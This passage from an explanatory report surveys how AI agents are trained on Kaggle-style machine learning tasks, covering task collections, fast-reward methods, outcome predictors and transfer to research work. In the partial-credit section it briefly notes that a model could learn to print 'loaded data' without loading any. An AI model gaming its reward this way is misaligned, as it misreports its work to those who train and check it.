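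Qiang and colleagues ranked eight models on 50 generated tasks and on 50 tasks from MLE-Dojo to see whether the generated tasks resembled real competitions. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.98, and the rankings differed only by two swaps between neighbouring models. But the models ranged from GPT-4o-mini to the far stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, so even a rough test would have put most of them in the right order. Similar rankings also don't show that a model would learn as much from the generated tasks as from real ones.

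OpenMLE-Gym, released in 2026, combines these approaches. It has 3,362 tasks that an extended version of the MLE-Smith pipeline made from datasets, 2,240 converted competitions, and 156 tasks that its developers picked by hand from papers and benchmarks. Of all the tasks, 87% are classification or regression, in which the agent predicts a category or a number. The collection offers little practice at the kind of work in RE-Bench, such as speeding up a GPU program.

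Other developers have chosen to use fewer tasks and check them more. The Kaggle-MLE Factory started from a catalogue of 11,649 competitions, and *MLExpert* used the 154 tasks that passed human review, plus 134 from MLE-Dojo. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026), which trains a model of similar size, also combines MLE-Dojo tasks with finished competitions that it converts automatically.

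### Three kinds of reuse

Some developers train on a benchmark's own tasks. *ML-Agent* (2025) collected 10,000 expert attempts on nine tasks, five from MLE-bench and four from an older suite, MLAgentBench, and tested the trained model on ten other MLE-bench tasks. MLE-Dojo allows this on a larger scale. It contains 68 MLE-bench competitions, but its evaluation set holds only 50 competitions, so at least 18 or so of the MLE-bench competitions must be in its training set.

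Others use the benchmark's tasks to create new ones. Zhou and colleagues had language models turn MLE-bench tasks into new tasks with small artificial datasets. For example, a task about images of animals became one about road damage.

The largest projects mainly copy the format of existing benchmarks. *Frontis-MA1* follows the design of MLE-Dojo, which follows that of MLE-bench. Each task has a public folder, hidden answers and a local grader. The Kaggle-MLE Factory, which also supplied tasks for *Sage-A1.5*, borrows MLE-bench's criteria for choosing competitions. Outside Kaggle, *MLExpert* copied the method of NatureBench, a benchmark based on scientific papers, to build training tasks from 164 other papers.

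Many projects do more than one of these. *MLExpert* and *Sage-A1.5* take tasks from MLE-Dojo and also convert their own, and OpenMLE-Gym's 156 hand-picked tasks include some from existing benchmarks. Only the first kind of reuse requires the benchmark's own data. A developer who copies the format needs just the published design and access to Kaggle.

### Removing overlap with the test

*Frontis-MA1*, *MLExpert* and *Sage-A1.5* remove every MLE-bench competition from their training tasks so that MLE-bench remains a fair test. This probably explains why *MLExpert* took only 134 tasks from MLE-Dojo. MLE-Dojo has a little over 200 tasks, and removing the 68 that are also in MLE-bench leaves about that many.

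Removing the overlap protects the test score, but it does little to limit what the model learns, so it would barely slow the development of AI research agents. A developer loses at most 75 competitions and can replace them with others that teach the same skills. *MLExpert* had not trained on any MLE-bench competition, yet training raised its medal rate on MLE-bench Lite from 37.9% to 72.7%.

Even if developers don't train on MLE-bench's own competitions, parts of the test may be familiar to the model. The Reddit competition is not in MLE-bench, so a developer could train on it. But MLE-bench has two competitions about detecting toxic comments, and a model that had practised on the Reddit task would have an advantage on both. This isn't cheating, since engineers also get better at problems they have seen before, but some of the improvement on MLE-bench may come from familiar types of problem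 and may not carry over to less familiar work.

### Licences and competition rules

Kaggle competitions differ in their licences and rules, and a developer who can download a dataset may not be allowed to redistribute it. Chan and colleagues left out of MLE-bench any dataset whose licence did not permit its use there, and released code that lets others rebuild the data.

MLE-Dojo's software downloads the original competition data through Kaggle's official interface rather than distributing it directly. Its developers link to every licence and set of rules but leave compliance to the user. They also prohibit commercial use of their dataset, including product development, without written permission. An AI company would presumably need that permission to train a commercial model on MLE-Dojo. The restriction is only a written term, and the download software works the same way for everyone.

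OpenMLE-Gym's developers screened competitions for their licences and rules, but still concluded that they could release the full data for only 1,415 of the 5,758 tasks. For the other 4,343, about three quarters of the collection, they release only prepare.py and metric.py. Anyone who can get the original files from Kaggle can run these two programs to rebuild the task. The licences therefore make the collection less convenient to use, but few tasks are unavailable as long as the files stay on Kaggle.

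## How can a model learn from tasks that take minutes or hours to score?

Converted competitions give a developer thousands of tasks, but the agent still has to run code that trains a model, often many times per attempt. In ordinary software engineering, a grader can often run its tests in seconds, compared with the average of 196 seconds per program that Zhou and colleagues measured on MLE-bench tasks. The execution time for one GRPO group is

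attempts per task × steps per attempt × seconds per step

At 196 seconds per step, a group of 8 attempts of 20 steps each, run one after another, takes about 8.7 hours. At 14.3 seconds per step, the average Zhou and colleagues reached with tiny datasets, the same group takes about 38 minutes.

A developer can run the eight attempts on eight machines at once, which cuts the wait from 8.7 hours to about 65 minutes. But the total machine time stays the same, and training needs many groups of attempts. Zhou and colleagues trained for 100 updates with a batch size of 16 and four attempts per task. If each batch contained 16 tasks and every attempt used its full 20 steps, the training run required 128,000 executions. These would take about 291 days of machine time at 196 seconds each, or 21 days at 14.3 seconds each.

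Researchers have tried learning more from each slow execution, training on single steps, shrinking the datasets, and predicting results without running the code. Some train a model on one known task to solve that task well, while others train a general skill and test it on competitions the model did not train on.

### Correcting for running time

When attempts run in parallel, some programs finish much sooner than others. Waiting for the slowest one leaves the other machines idle, but updating the model with only the results received so far can give fast programs too much influence.

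Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, trained a model with ordinary reinforcement learning on the MLE-bench competition about requests for free pizza. The model's programs became faster and faster until it settled on a logistic regression that ran in under a second and scored 0.64, although slower programs scored higher.

Suppose an agent working on the Reddit competition is equally likely to write a logistic regression, which runs in 10 seconds, or a set of boosted decision trees, which runs in 100. Yang and colleagues estimate the number of results from each kind of program by multiplying its probability by the training period and dividing by its running time. In 1,000 seconds, that gives 50 results from the logistic regression and 5 from the trees. The logistic regression therefore gets ten times as many updates, even if the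 trees are better.

Their remedy, *duration-aware gradients*, multiplies each update by the program's running time, which makes the totals equal (50 × 10 = 5 × 100). In practice, they also divide by the average running time in the batch so that long runs don't cause huge updates.

The estimate assumes that the machines split their time equally between the two kinds of program. If each machine instead picks a new program whenever it finishes one, it will complete about as many slow programs as fast ones in the long run, and the correction will favour the slow ones. Slow programs would still be at a disadvantage when they hit the time limit or when the trainer updates the model before they finish. The size of the bias therefore depends on the training system. In the experiments the correction helped, and the model found slower and better solutions such as boosted trees, though running times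 still tended to fall during training.

Yang and colleagues also give partial credit. A program that fails completely earns −10. A separate, unchanging copy of the model inserts print statements into the agent's code to mark steps such as loading the data, and each statement that appears in the output adds 0.1. A program that runs properly earns its score on the test data. The copy has to be separate because a model that inserted its own statements could learn to print "loaded data" without loading any.

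Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, was trained separately on each of 12 MLE-bench tasks using PPO (proximal policy optimization), the method from which GRPO was developed. Training on each task took one to three days on eight A100 GPUs, or roughly 190 to 580 GPU hours. The trained models beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the AIDE scaffold on nine of the 12 tasks, counting one where Claude produced no valid entry. The average improvement was 22%. On a leaf classification task, the trained model's error was 0.124, compared with 0.436 for Claude.

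This comparison favors the trained models. Their reward was the score on the hidden test labels, and the reported result is the best score among 128 final programs on those same labels. Claude had to choose its entry without seeing a test score. Yang and colleagues also left out tasks on which the small model could not produce a single valid program in 128 tries.

The method optimizes a known task. In effect, it searches for a good program and stores what it has learned in the model's weights. The conference abstract of *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* likewise compares methods by how well they solve "a given MLE task". The method produces 12 specialised models, and Yang and colleagues leave training one agent on several tasks and testing it on new ones to future work.

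### Rewarding speed

Duration-aware gradients are meant to remove the advantage of fast programs. Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, instead make speed part of the goal. They train the model to earn as much reward as possible per unit of time, using

adjusted reward = reward − rate × running time

where the rate is an estimate of the reward that a good choice of programs would earn per second. An hour of computing then has a price, namely what the agent could have earned in that hour by doing something else.

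Suppose the boosted trees reach an AUC of 0.90 in 100 seconds and the logistic regression reaches 0.85 in 10. If the rate starts at 0, the agent prefers the trees, which earn 0.90 ÷ 100 = 0.009 per second. That becomes the new rate. The trees' adjusted reward is then 0.90 − 0.009 × 100 = 0, while the logistic regression's is 0.85 − 0.009 × 10 = 0.76. The agent switches to the logistic regression, which raises the rate to 0.085 per second. At that rate, the trees' adjusted reward is −7.6 and the logistic regression's is 0, so the agent keeps the logistic regression. Tian and Yang prove that, in a simplified setting with exact estimates, this procedure always reaches the best possible rate. In real training, they estimate the rate from earlier attempts.

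Tian and Yang give every failure a reward of −10 and treat it as having used the full time limit. If a crash earned no reward, a program that failed on its first line would have an adjusted reward of almost 0 and would score higher than a working program whose adjusted reward is negative.

They trained Qwen3.5-4B on the 22 tasks of MLE-bench Lite with the new method and with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the same total running time for each. The new method's average reward was 19.2% higher, excluding the tasks with the largest and smallest gains. On a task that involved identifying who wrote horror stories, the ordinary method produced 1,200 boosted trees that ran for 13 seconds and had an error of 0.727. The new method produced a logistic regression that took 5 seconds and had an error of 0.469.

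The second test was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight GPUs. The agent proposed changes and a separate frontier model wrote the code. Given the same time, the new method got below the target loss by a margin 85.7% larger than the ordinary method's. One of the new method's edits rewrote part of the optimizer as a custom GPU program.

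Both tests optimize known tasks. Reward per second is also a strange goal for a competition, because ten classifiers with an AUC of 0.85 are not worth more than one with 0.90. It makes more sense early on, when a quick result can help the agent decide what to try next, or in a speedrun, which is scored by time.

### Training on one step at a time

To teach a general skill, Cai and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the 134 MLE-Dojo competitions that are not in MLE-bench. Their method, AceGRPO, reduces each attempt to one step. The agent writes or revises a single program, the program runs, and the agent immediately receives a reward. Eight attempts at 196 seconds each take about 26 minutes of machine time instead of 8.7 hours.

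A model trained only on first drafts would not learn to fix or improve programs, so AceGRPO keeps the results in a buffer and uses them as new starting points. If a program for the Reddit competition crashes, the program and its error message become a debugging task. If it runs, the program and its score become an improvement task. Each execution therefore contributes to an update and later serves as practice material. Full attempts would also produce crashes and mediocre programs to work on, but the agent would have to rerun all the earlier steps each time.

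The reward combines the quality of the new program with its improvement over the old one:

reward = 0.7 × new score + 0.3 × (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

The reward adds a term for the revised program's score to a term for how much of the remaining gap to a perfect score the revision closes. Scores are leaderboard ranks between 0 and 1. An invalid program earns 0, and the improvement term cannot be negative. A revision that raises the score from 0.70 to 0.85 closes half of the remaining gap and earns 0.595 + 0.15 = 0.745, while one that stays at 0.70 earns 0.49. The improvement term seems to matter a great deal. After 200 training steps with this reward, the model won medals in 37.3% of MLE-bench Lite competitions, up from 27.3% before training. When the reward was the new score alone, it won medals in only 19.7%.

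AceGRPO favors starting points in the buffer with a high value, which is the product of reward spread and remaining headroom described earlier. This preference is weak at first and grows as the buffer fills. A starting point with a value of 0.3 is initially about 1.3 times as likely to be chosen as one with a value of 0, and later about 20 times as likely. The method also avoids starting points used in the last few steps, so that a few tasks don't dominate the selection.

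The main run had 400 training steps, each with eight attempts from each of eight starting points, for a total of 25,600 executions. It took two days on 16 H200 GPUs for the model and 80 cheaper RTX 4090s for the agent's programs. At 196 seconds each, the executions would take the 80 GPUs about 17 hours. If each attempt had 20 steps, with one execution per step, the executions would take more than 14 days.

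| Training method | Medal rate on MLE-bench Lite |
|---|---|
| None | 27.3% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 34.9% |
| Imitating 14,000 examples from the AceGRPO run | 36.4% |
| AceGRPO without adaptive choice of tasks | 42.7% |
| AceGRPO without the buffer | 45.5% |
| Full AceGRPO | 51.5% |

The full method's gain equals five or six more medals out of 22. Cai and colleagues repeated the main evaluation three times, and the trained model's medal rate had a standard deviation of 8.6 points, so the order of the two partial versions may be due to chance. The gap between the full method and the untrained model is much less likely to be. GPT-5.2, a far larger model, had a medal rate of 56.1% in the same tests.

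A possible drawback of training on single steps is that an agent gets no direct credit for a step that only helps later, such as building a slow but reliable way to check its own results. Still, the trained model kept improving throughout the 12 hours it had for each test, while the original model mostly stopped improving within six. The trained model also needed fewer than four steps on average to produce its first valid entry, compared with more than 18 for the original.

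Zhou and colleagues also object that AceGRPO generates attempts while the model is being updated. Some attempts therefore come from a slightly older version of the model, which can make the updates less accurate. They argue that it is better to make the tasks fast enough for the current model to make complete attempts.

### Making the tasks smaller

Zhou and colleagues found that dataset size accounts for most of the running time. Their MLE-bench seed tasks average about 4.1 million samples. SandMLE, their system, generates new tasks with 50 to 200 samples each, because deleting most of the data from the seed tasks would change the test sets and make the old medal thresholds meaningless.

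One seed is a competition to identify animals in photographs. A language model keeps its structure, 23 image classes with a few very common ones, but changes the subject to road damage seen from a moving car. It also adds motion blur and creates a rule for labeling images based partly on how many pixels lie on edges. A second model writes code that draws 147 artificial images and labels them by the rule. The code also trains several simple classifiers, whose scores help set the medal thresholds. Two more models write the grader and the task description.

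The system runs the code to test it and discards tasks whose thresholds are in the wrong order, such as a silver threshold above gold. This left 912 of the 1,200 initial tasks, of which Zhou and colleagues used 848 for training and 64 for validation. On average, programs run more than 13 times as fast on the new tasks as on the originals.

The 60 seeds were MLE-bench's 38 medium-difficulty competitions, its 15 hard ones and its seven development tasks. The first test used MLE-bench Lite, which comes from the same benchmark but shares no competitions with the seeds. A second test used 62 competitions from MLE-Dojo. SandMLE is thus a way to train a general skill.

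The training uses complete attempts and the stepped reward described earlier. Each program may run for up to 90 seconds, and the trainer ignores any attempt that runs longer. In the final tests, programs may run for up to four hours.

Zhou and colleagues report medal rates 20.3% to 66.9% higher than those of models fine-tuned on attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the 60 seed tasks. These are relative gains on a test of only 22 competitions:

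| Model size | Medals, untrained | Medals, after imitation | Medals, after SandMLE | Relative gain over imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 3 | 3 | 5 | 66.9% |
| 14 billion | 4 | 4 | 5 | 24.7% |
| 30 billion | 3 | 5 | 6 | 20.3% |

Each model won one or two more medals than its imitation-trained counterpart. None of these results is convincing alone, although it helps that all three models improved. Results with other scaffolds were mixed. With AIDE, the 30-billion-parameter model won three medals both before and after training, but with AIRA, another search scaffold, it went from four to six.

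The MLE-Dojo results are more informative because they cover more competitions and use leaderboard positions. With MLE-Dojo's own scaffold, SandMLE raised the same model's average score from 29.1 to 38.6 out of 100 and the share of competitions with valid entries from 71.0% to 83.9%. After imitation, only 17.7% of the model's entries were valid. Imitation seems to have taught it habits that suited one scaffold but failed in another. With AIDE, the gain from SandMLE was much smaller, from 26.0 to 28.7.

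AceGRPO and SandMLE each roughly doubled the medal rate of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on MLE-bench Lite, AceGRPO from 27.3% and SandMLE from 13.6%. Their results are hard to compare because the starting rates, model versions and scaffolds differed. A developer could combine the two methods by training on single steps with small datasets.

Small datasets probably teach some skills better than others. With 150 images, an agent can practise fixing errors, choosing features and checking a submission, but it can't learn much about when a large neural network is worth hours of training, because with so little data it almost never is.

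### Predicting results without running the code

An experienced engineer can often tell without running any code that a program will fail, or that one approach suits the data better than another. If a language model could do this reliably, a developer could skip many runs.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, tested whether models can tell which of two programs will score higher without running them. They used 18,438 pairs of programs that agents had written for 26 MLE-bench tasks, and gave the model both programs and a written analysis of the data. DeepSeek-V3.2 was right 61.5% of the time and GPT-5.1 58.8%, compared with 50% for guessing and 50.8% for always picking the more complex program. Without the written analysis, accuracy was only about 57%. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) reviews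 other work and similarly concludes that models beat chance but are far from perfect.

Even a weak predictor can be useful in search, because the agent can write many candidates quickly and run only the most promising. Zheng and colleagues built an agent that does this. They report that it reached good solutions six times as fast as an agent that runs every candidate, and that its final performance was 6% better.

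A *research preference model* is a language model that ranks proposed experiments before anyone runs them. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 tasks from published machine learning papers. At each step, an agent writes 15 candidate experiments. The preference model is given earlier programs and their scores, and compares the candidates in pairs in a knockout tournament. Only the winner runs in full.

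In 24 hours, the agent's average score rose from 0.684 to 0.711, where 1 matches the best published result. A second version, which first runs pilot experiments of up to five minutes, for example on part of the data, reached 0.729. To estimate the upper limit, Foster and colleagues ran all the candidates but counted only the time of the best one, which gave 0.748. The version with pilots therefore achieved about 70% of the possible gain. Both versions reached the ordinary agent's 24-hour score in about 15 hours.

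Pilot experiments also improved accuracy in a separate test on 1,000 pairs of programs. Individual models that only read the code and its history were right 65% to 67% of the time. Accuracy rose to 79% with five minutes of pilots and 84% with four hours, so most of the benefit came from the first five minutes. The agent's pilots predicted the full results less well when they left out the learning-rate schedule or simplified the data augmentation.

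Foster and colleagues chose ranking because language models were unreliable at predicting actual scores. *MLE-World* suggests that training can partly fix this. Its developers fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on 497,056 recorded executions to predict what a program will print, including error messages and the validation score. On new programs for the same 17 MLE-bench tasks, its output matched the real output 77.9% of the time, compared with 41.1% for the best model without this training.

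The model also gives a confidence level, and the agent runs the program when confidence is low. It also runs any program with a new best predicted score, because only real results can decide the final entry. This filter cut real execution time by 30% to 40% compared with the same search methods without it, while final performance was broadly the same.

These savings depend on having the records already. The predictor needed about 19 times as many executions as the whole AceGRPO run. Its accuracy fell to 53.3% on three tasks left out of its training, and it was worst at predicting timeouts, where mistakes waste the most time. The approach makes most sense for a developer that returns to the same tasks repeatedly, as happens in training.

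In these search studies, the agent's weights stay fixed and the predictor helps it solve a known task. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) instead uses predictions to train the agent. A language model reads each program and estimates its score, and the estimate replaces the real reward in a version of GRPO, so training doesn't have to wait for programs to run. The paper acknowledges that predicted results can differ from real ones.

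That matters more in training than in search. Suppose a predictor compares two attempts and picks the right one 61.5% of the time. With the standard GRPO formula, 61.5% of the updates push the model in the right direction and 38.5% in the wrong one, so the average push is 23% as strong as it would be with a perfect predictor. If the errors are random, the developer can make up for this with several times as many attempts, which still saves time when a prediction takes seconds and an execution takes hours.

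But the predictor's errors are unlikely to be random. If it overrates programs that use fashionable methods, for instance, every update makes such programs more common, whether or not they work. A model trained only on predictions never discovers the error because, unlike a search agent, it never runs the programs. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) proposes training agents mainly against a predictor and occasionally running real experiments, using the results to improve the predictor as well. This could catch some of the errors, but the developer would have to keep using compute for real runs, especially of the new kinds of program that the agent learns to write.

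## Do agents trained on competitions get better at other research work?

The size of the risk from training a model on machine learning competitions depends on transfer, meaning how far an improvement on the training tasks carries over to other work. A model that had only learned to win MLE-bench's 75 competitions would do little to speed up AI progress, because AI developers don't need the programs it would write, such as one that finds cacti in aerial photographs. But if practice on competitions makes a model better at any work that involves training models, it could help build its own successors.

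A gain is more informative the less the test resembles the training. The possible tests form a rough ladder:

| Test | What differs from training | What a gain would show |
|---|---|---|
| Same task | Nothing | The model can solve that task |
| New competitions | The problem and the data | It has learned skills that competitions share |
| New scaffold | The tools and procedure around the model | The skills don't depend on one way of working |
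| New kind of research task | The type of work | The skills are useful outside prediction contests |
| Real research at a developer | Nobody supplies the task, the metric or the grader | Training on competitions speeds up AI development |

Yang and colleagues trained a separate model for each of 12 competitions and tested each model only on the competition it was trained on. Most later projects test agents on competitions left out of training, and a few also test them on work other than competitions.

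### New competitions

The most complete public example is *Frontis-MA1*, which trained an open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to carry out four operations. *Draft* writes a first program for a task, *improve* revises a working program, *debug* repairs a broken one, and *crossover* combines two programs. A search procedure called OpenMLE-Evo chooses the operation and the earlier programs to apply it to. In a leaf identification competition, for instance, the model first debugged its early programs. It then used *crossover* to combine an image network with a model that used measurements of each leaf, and later used *improve* to replace the image network with a better one. The best of three runs beat 94.5% of the human entrants and won a bronze medal.

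The supervised stage used 26,259 examples, about three quarters of them drafts. For the drafts, other models, mainly GLM-4.7, wrote programs for the training tasks, and the developers ran every program and kept the best few for each task. To get examples of revision, they had GLM-4.7 run whole searches and picked out sequences of steps that ended in a medal-level program. In the longer sequences, another model kept only the steps that contributed to the final program and discarded those that only avoided a timeout, for example by training for fewer rounds.

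In the reinforcement learning stage, the model practised drafting half the time and each of the other operations about a sixth of the time, with 16 attempts per group. Sampling favoured starting programs that scored well, had not been used often, and had earlier revisions with widely differing rewards. Differing rewards matter because, as in GRPO, a group of attempts that all earn the same reward provides no training signal.

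The developers then compared the original and trained models on MLE-bench Lite, using the same search procedure and 12 hours per competition on one consumer GPU. The medal rate rose from 39.39% to 60.61%, or from 26 medals to 40 over three runs of 22 competitions. This gap is much larger than the variation between runs, which had standard deviations of 5.67 and 7.73 points. The trained model won almost five more medals per run but produced only two more valid entries, so it did more than learn to avoid broken submissions. The same training raised the medal rate of an older 30-billion-parameter model from 34.85% to 53.03%. The training tasks excluded every MLE-bench competition, so these gains are good evidence that the training transfers to new competitions.

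It is less clear which stage caused the improvement, because the developers report no medal rate for the model after the supervised stage alone. GLM-4.7, the main teacher, had a medal rate of 51.52% with the same search procedure. The student did better, which suggests that reinforcement learning helped. But the student had imitated only the teacher's best work, which could also explain the gain, and it won just six more medals in 66 attempts.

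*ML-Agent* shows that transfer can also fail. It trained a 7-billion-parameter model on nine tasks, first to imitate attempts that tried deliberately varied ideas and then with rewards for single steps. On ten other MLE-bench competitions, the model improved the programs it started with by an average of 15.9%.

When the developers skipped the imitation stage and applied reinforcement learning directly to the model's ordinary chat version, the agent improved the starting programs by 13% on familiar tasks but made them 12% worse on new ones. When they kept the imitation stage but rewarded whole attempts instead of single steps, the agent improved the programs by 10.7% on familiar tasks but only 2.9% on new ones. Both versions would have appeared to work if they had been tested only on familiar tasks.

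The number of training tasks seemed to matter too. Reinforcement learning on three, six and nine tasks improved results on new competitions by about 3%, 6% and 16%, while imitation alone led to almost no gain. However, two competitions, on detecting whale calls and cleaning up scanned documents, account for almost four fifths of the 15.9% average gain from nine tasks, and the median gain was only 1.8%. If the trend continues even so, training on thousands of tasks should transfer much better than training on a small benchmark.

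### Separating the model from the search

A search procedure can raise a score without changing the model, so a fair test of training must use the same search procedure throughout. The Frontis-MA1 developers also ran an older search procedure, AIRA-Evo, which chooses programs to revise mainly by their scores. OpenMLE-Evo also considers how much a program improved on its predecessor and how unusual its method is, and gives the model short notes on related attempts instead of a long history.

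One of the two test suites, NatureBench Lite, consists of ten tasks from papers in *Nature* and related journals. An agent has four hours and no web search, and the main measure is how often it matches or beats the published result.

| Model | Search | Medal rate, MLE-bench Lite | Published results matched, NatureBench Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | AIRA-Evo | Not reported | 20% |
| Original | OpenMLE-Evo | 39.39% | 50% |
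| Trained | AIRA-Evo | 53.03% | Not reported |
| Trained | OpenMLE-Evo | 60.61% | 70% |

On MLE-bench Lite, training added about 21 points and the better search added about 8. On NatureBench Lite, training added 20 points and the better search added 30. The two search gains are not directly comparable because the developers measured one with the trained model and the other with the original model. The gains from training and search may also overlap, since a model that has learned to revise programs well may gain less from the search.

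An enhanced search that adds general lessons from other competitions and runs several programs in parallel raised the trained model's medal rate to 71.21%, with the same total computing time on the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger general model, had a medal rate of 72.73% in OpenAI's Codex scaffold. A fairly small model can therefore come close to a leading one on competitions if a developer trains both the model and the search for them.

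These results are not a strong test of how the trained model performs in a new scaffold, because both search procedures use the same four operations and the developers collected some of their training examples from AIRA-Evo searches. The developers did not test the model in a general coding tool such as Claude Code. It might not do as well there, since Zhou and colleagues found that the gain with SandMLE varied greatly between scaffolds.

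### Outside Kaggle

The 20-point gain on NatureBench Lite is two more tasks out of ten, which could easily be luck. The tasks also resemble the training more than their source suggests. Although the subjects are new to the model, eight of the ten tasks require a prediction or a classification, such as how a mutation affects a protein, which is much like the work in a Kaggle competition. Several of Frontis-MA1's developers also helped create NatureBench, so the test isn't fully independent.

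Comparisons with other models offer slight evidence that training raised competition scores more than wider ability. With OpenMLE-Evo, the trained model's medal rate of 60.61% was close to those of two general models, MiniMax M3 (59.09%) and GLM-5.2 (62.12%). On NatureBench Lite, MiniMax M3 also matched seven published results, but GLM-5.2 matched all ten. Both general models used Claude Code for that test, so the scaffold may explain some of the difference.

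*ML-AutoResearch* tests a wider range of work. Its developers had GPT-5 propose 1,000 research topics, find a real dataset for each topic that needed one, and write a starting program and a grader. After automatic checks, 555 tasks remained. The developers then trained three Qwen3 models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, to imitate about 17,000 of GPT-5's better attempts.

The trained models' overall scores rose by 5.7%, 9.1% and 5.9% on MLGym, a suite that includes many reinforcement learning tasks. On MLAgentBench, the largest model's average score rose from 0.126 to 0.420, with a standard deviation between runs of almost 0.2 after training. The test closest to a developer's work was AutoResearch, in which the agent edits the script that trains a small language model. The trained agents lowered that model's measured prediction error by 5% compared with the baselines.

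The training examples used MLGym's own format, so some of the models' gains there may have come from knowing how to use its tools. This is less likely to explain the results on the other two suites. The untrained models mostly failed by making the same kind of useless edit until they ran out of steps. The trained models usually escaped these loops, and their most common failure became a badly formatted submission. The models may have carried over mainly working habits, such as trying something else when an approach fails, which would be useful in almost any research task.

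But the models practised on invented tasks, not competitions, and they learned by copying a much stronger model, so the gains don't show that practice on Kaggle would have the same effect. When the developers used a weaker teacher, Qwen3-32B, the 8-billion-parameter model's average MLGym score rose by only 3.0%, and in one of three runs it fell from 0.63 to 0.55.

A second benchmark can test the same kind of work the agents were trained on. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* tests its agents on DSBench, which shares no tasks with their training set but also consists of Kaggle problems.

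Inventing a method is a bigger step away from competitions. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) took five well-regarded papers from 2025 and removed each paper's new method, but kept the data, the grader and the older methods it was compared with. An agent had to invent a method that beat the older ones. An agent built on GPT-5 did so in one of 15 runs, and in that run it also beat the original paper's method. Agents built on the later models Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were similarly unreliable.

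GPT-5 was much better at competitions. *Pro² Agent* lists a GPT-5 agent with a medal rate of 35.1% on the full MLE-bench. The scaffolds and standards of success differ, but a model can evidently do well on Kaggle and still struggle to invent methods. Garikaparthi and colleagues attribute the failures partly to impatience, poor time management and overconfidence in weak ideas. Training on long competitions might well help with the first two. It is less clear that it would help with the third, because a standard method is often good enough for a medal on Kaggle. ResearchGym did not compare agents before and after training on competitions, and current models are probably more reliable.

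### Skill or memory?

A model might also do well on a "new" competition because it remembers the winning solution. Kaggle entrants publish their code and explain their methods, and language models learn from large amounts of public text. In early experiments for MLE-bench, GPT-4's base model could recite several rows of data from Kaggle's well-known Titanic competition.

Chan and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-4o in 2024. They measured how familiar each competition was to the base model by averaging the probability it gave to each word or word fragment in the competition page and the five most popular discussion posts. GPT-4o did not score better on more familiar competitions. Disguising the competition descriptions barely changed its medal rate (8.5% with the originals, 8.4% with the disguised ones). A program that compared the medal-winning code with public Kaggle notebooks found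 no plagiarism.

These tests are reassuring about GPT-4o but leave the question open for later models. Memory helps most when a model can act on what it remembers, and GPT-4o often failed to produce a valid entry. A stronger model could recall that a certain kind of network won and then build it. It might also recognize a disguised competition from the data files, which were unchanged. Developers now train on Kaggle material deliberately, and newer models have probably read more about MLE-bench itself. Chan and colleagues offer no guarantees about future models. Even for GPT-4o, the result was imprecise. With standard errors of 0.6 and 1.0 points, the tests could have missed a two-point advantage from memory, which is almost a quarter of GPT-4o's score.

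Comparing the same model before and after training removes part of the problem. The original Qwen model and Frontis-MA1 learned from the same Kaggle discussions, so memorization of them cannot explain the whole gain. Training could still have made the model better at using what it had memorized. Removing the test competitions from the training set may not be enough either, because Kaggle often runs sequels. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* reports that a gold-medal entry in one mathematics competition reused code from the winner of an earlier one in the same series. A cleaner test would use competitions that began after the model's training data ended.

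The same paper provides evidence that some knowledge carries over. An AI agent read winning solutions from 148 competitions and wrote down general lessons. Another agent then used these notes on 12 other competitions, chosen so that none of the winning solutions could have drawn on them. Its results improved on all 12, and the improvement was statistically significant on 11. In an energy forecasting task, every run with the notes beat the best run without them, although none of the related competitions was about energy.

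An agent's own experience seems to help less. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, gave five agents a series of related tasks with 30 minutes for each. One copy of each agent kept its files and conversation from earlier tasks, and another started fresh each time. A quarter of the way through the time limit, the copies with experience led by an average of 24 points out of 100. By the deadline the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points, and the experienced copy was still ahead for only two of the five agents. Experience mostly helped the agents produce a first working solution sooner. The notes from human winners probably raised final scores more because they contained better methods than the agents would have found themselves.

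Neither study changed a model's weights, so the results may not apply to training. But they show that a developer can get some of the benefit of competition practice by giving an agent good notes.

### What competitions leave out

An agent that enters the Kaggle competition on Reddit comments doesn't choose the goal, dataset or metric, because the organisers did much of the research before anyone entered. They decided that a useful classifier should work on rules it had never seen, collected about 2,000 labelled comments, and chose a metric that scores each rule separately and averages the scores, so that a common rule can't dominate the result.

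Even ResearchGym supplies the question, the data and the metric, which researchers at an AI developer often have to create themselves. Those researchers also have to decide which ideas deserve an expensive experiment and when to give up on one. The Frontis-MA1 developers acknowledge that their reward reflects how well a finished program scores, not whether an idea is promising or worth more computing time. They consider their system better at optimizing solutions than at judging which ideas to pursue.

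Competitions may also teach bad habits. A Kaggle entrant can win a medal by combining many models for a tiny gain in accuracy, which would often waste computing time in real research.

Still, an agent could speed up research even if people chose the problem and the metric. As Chan and colleagues note, competitions exercise skills that AI developers need, such as preparing large datasets, managing long training runs and finding out why a model performs badly. If the work left to agents takes up 60% of a project's time and they reduce it to almost nothing, the project goes about 2.5 times as fast. At 90%, it goes about ten times as fast. The speedup therefore depends heavily on how much of a developer's research resembles a competition. None of these training studies measured that share or tested its agents on a developer's real projects.

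## Can rubrics and AI judges supply the reward where no automatic score exists?

A program can measure how accurate a classifier is, but not whether someone has faithfully repeated a published experiment or written a sensible plan for a new one. For such work, a developer can write a rubric and have an AI judge score each attempt against it. PaperBench did this in 2025, but it had too few rubrics for training and its judge was expensive. In later projects, language models wrote the rubrics and developers trained models on the scores. The models improved, although the judges agree only loosely with human experts.

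### How PaperBench turns a rubric into a score

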